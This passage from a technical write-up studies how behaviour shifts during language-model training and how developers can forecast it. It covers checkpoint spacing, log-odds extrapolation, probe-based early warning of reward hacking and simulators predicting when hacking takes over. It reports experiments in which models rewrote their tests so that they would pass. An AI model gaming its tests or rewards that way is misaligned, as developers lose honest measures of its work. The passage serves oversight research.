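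Averaging can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose a model works on ten types of task and abruptly stops planning on one more of them every 100 steps. The average rate of planning then falls by ten percentage points each time, which looks like steady drift. In *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, the combined frequency of ten words associated with reflection, including "mistake", "verify" and "check", rose gradually during R1-Zero's training, although one of the ten, "wait", rose in a late burst. Averaging over repeated runs also blurs an abrupt change if the change comes at a different step in each run.

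Wide gaps between checkpoints can make a gradual change look abrupt. In the replicator illustration, a developer who saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps would see the unapproved form go from 1% to 99.6% and might call the change abrupt. Checkpoints every 100 steps would show a gradual S-shaped curve. Wide gaps can also hide a change that reverses. In a coding experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models tried to rewrite their tests during the first ten steps, mostly failed, and turned to honest solutions until about step 25. They then went back to rewriting tests, using a method that worked. Checkpoints at steps 0 and 100 would miss the honest period.

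### Early warning and short runs

The shape of the curve determines what a short run can reveal about a long one.

| Shape | Straight-line forecast from a short run | Best early warning |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Roughly right while the pressure stays the same | The trend itself |
| Levelling off | Too pessimistic | The first few checkpoints |
| S-shaped | Far too optimistic | Growth in the few unapproved traces |
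| Sudden break | Useless | Tests of something that changes before the form does |

In the replicator illustration, the unapproved form reaches 50% at step 460. A straight line through the log-odds at steps 0 and 100 predicts this correctly, while a straight line through the shares predicts about step 2,900. The log-odds forecast needs a lot of data. With 10,000 traces per checkpoint, chance error would move it by up to about 90 steps in either direction. With 200 traces, the developer would expect to find two unapproved traces at step 0 and five at step 100, a difference that chance could easily produce. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly point out that a small test set can make a weak ability look entirely absent.

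Extrapolating log-odds in a straight line also fails if the dynamics are different. Under plain gradient ascent, with the learning rate chosen earlier, this method would predict a takeover at about step 2,400, but it would actually come at step 605. A third checkpoint would help by showing whether the log-odds are accelerating, which would suggest that the takeover will come sooner than the straight line predicts.

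Short runs can mislead in other ways. Anyone who stopped the experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* at step 20 would have concluded that hacking was dying out. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that when a model trained on a single question, words such as "recheck" became more common mainly after about step 1,250. When it trained on about 1,200 questions, those words became slightly less common. A forecast from a short run therefore applies only to similar data.

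Warning of a sudden break has to come from some other measure. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found one for reward hacking. A score from direct probes of the model rose about 40 steps before the hacking rate did, and it identified checkpoints that showed little hacking but were about to hack much more. A comparable signal for erosion might be the plan's causal importance. If a model stops relying on its plan before it stops writing one, altering a planned step would have less effect on the answer while the layout still looked intact. Nobody has tested whether erosion happens in that order.

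Distance from a trusted policy is a less reliable warning sign. Pan and colleagues tried to detect harmful policies by measuring how far their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Each detector they describe scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Forecasts that use complete runs of a smaller model have done better. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator that tracks the log-odds of correct, hacking and other outcomes for each question, and learns how each batch of results shifts those odds, including for other questions. They fitted it to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict when hacking would take over in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its median predicted onset was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the larger model.

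A developer could try the same method on the form of reasoning by labelling each trace as planned or unplanned. The small runs would probably have to continue until some of them stopped producing planned traces, since a simulator can't learn how fast a change happens if the change isn't in its data. The method also assumes that the larger model will show the same kinds of behaviour as the smaller one, and in the traffic simulation the larger networks did not.
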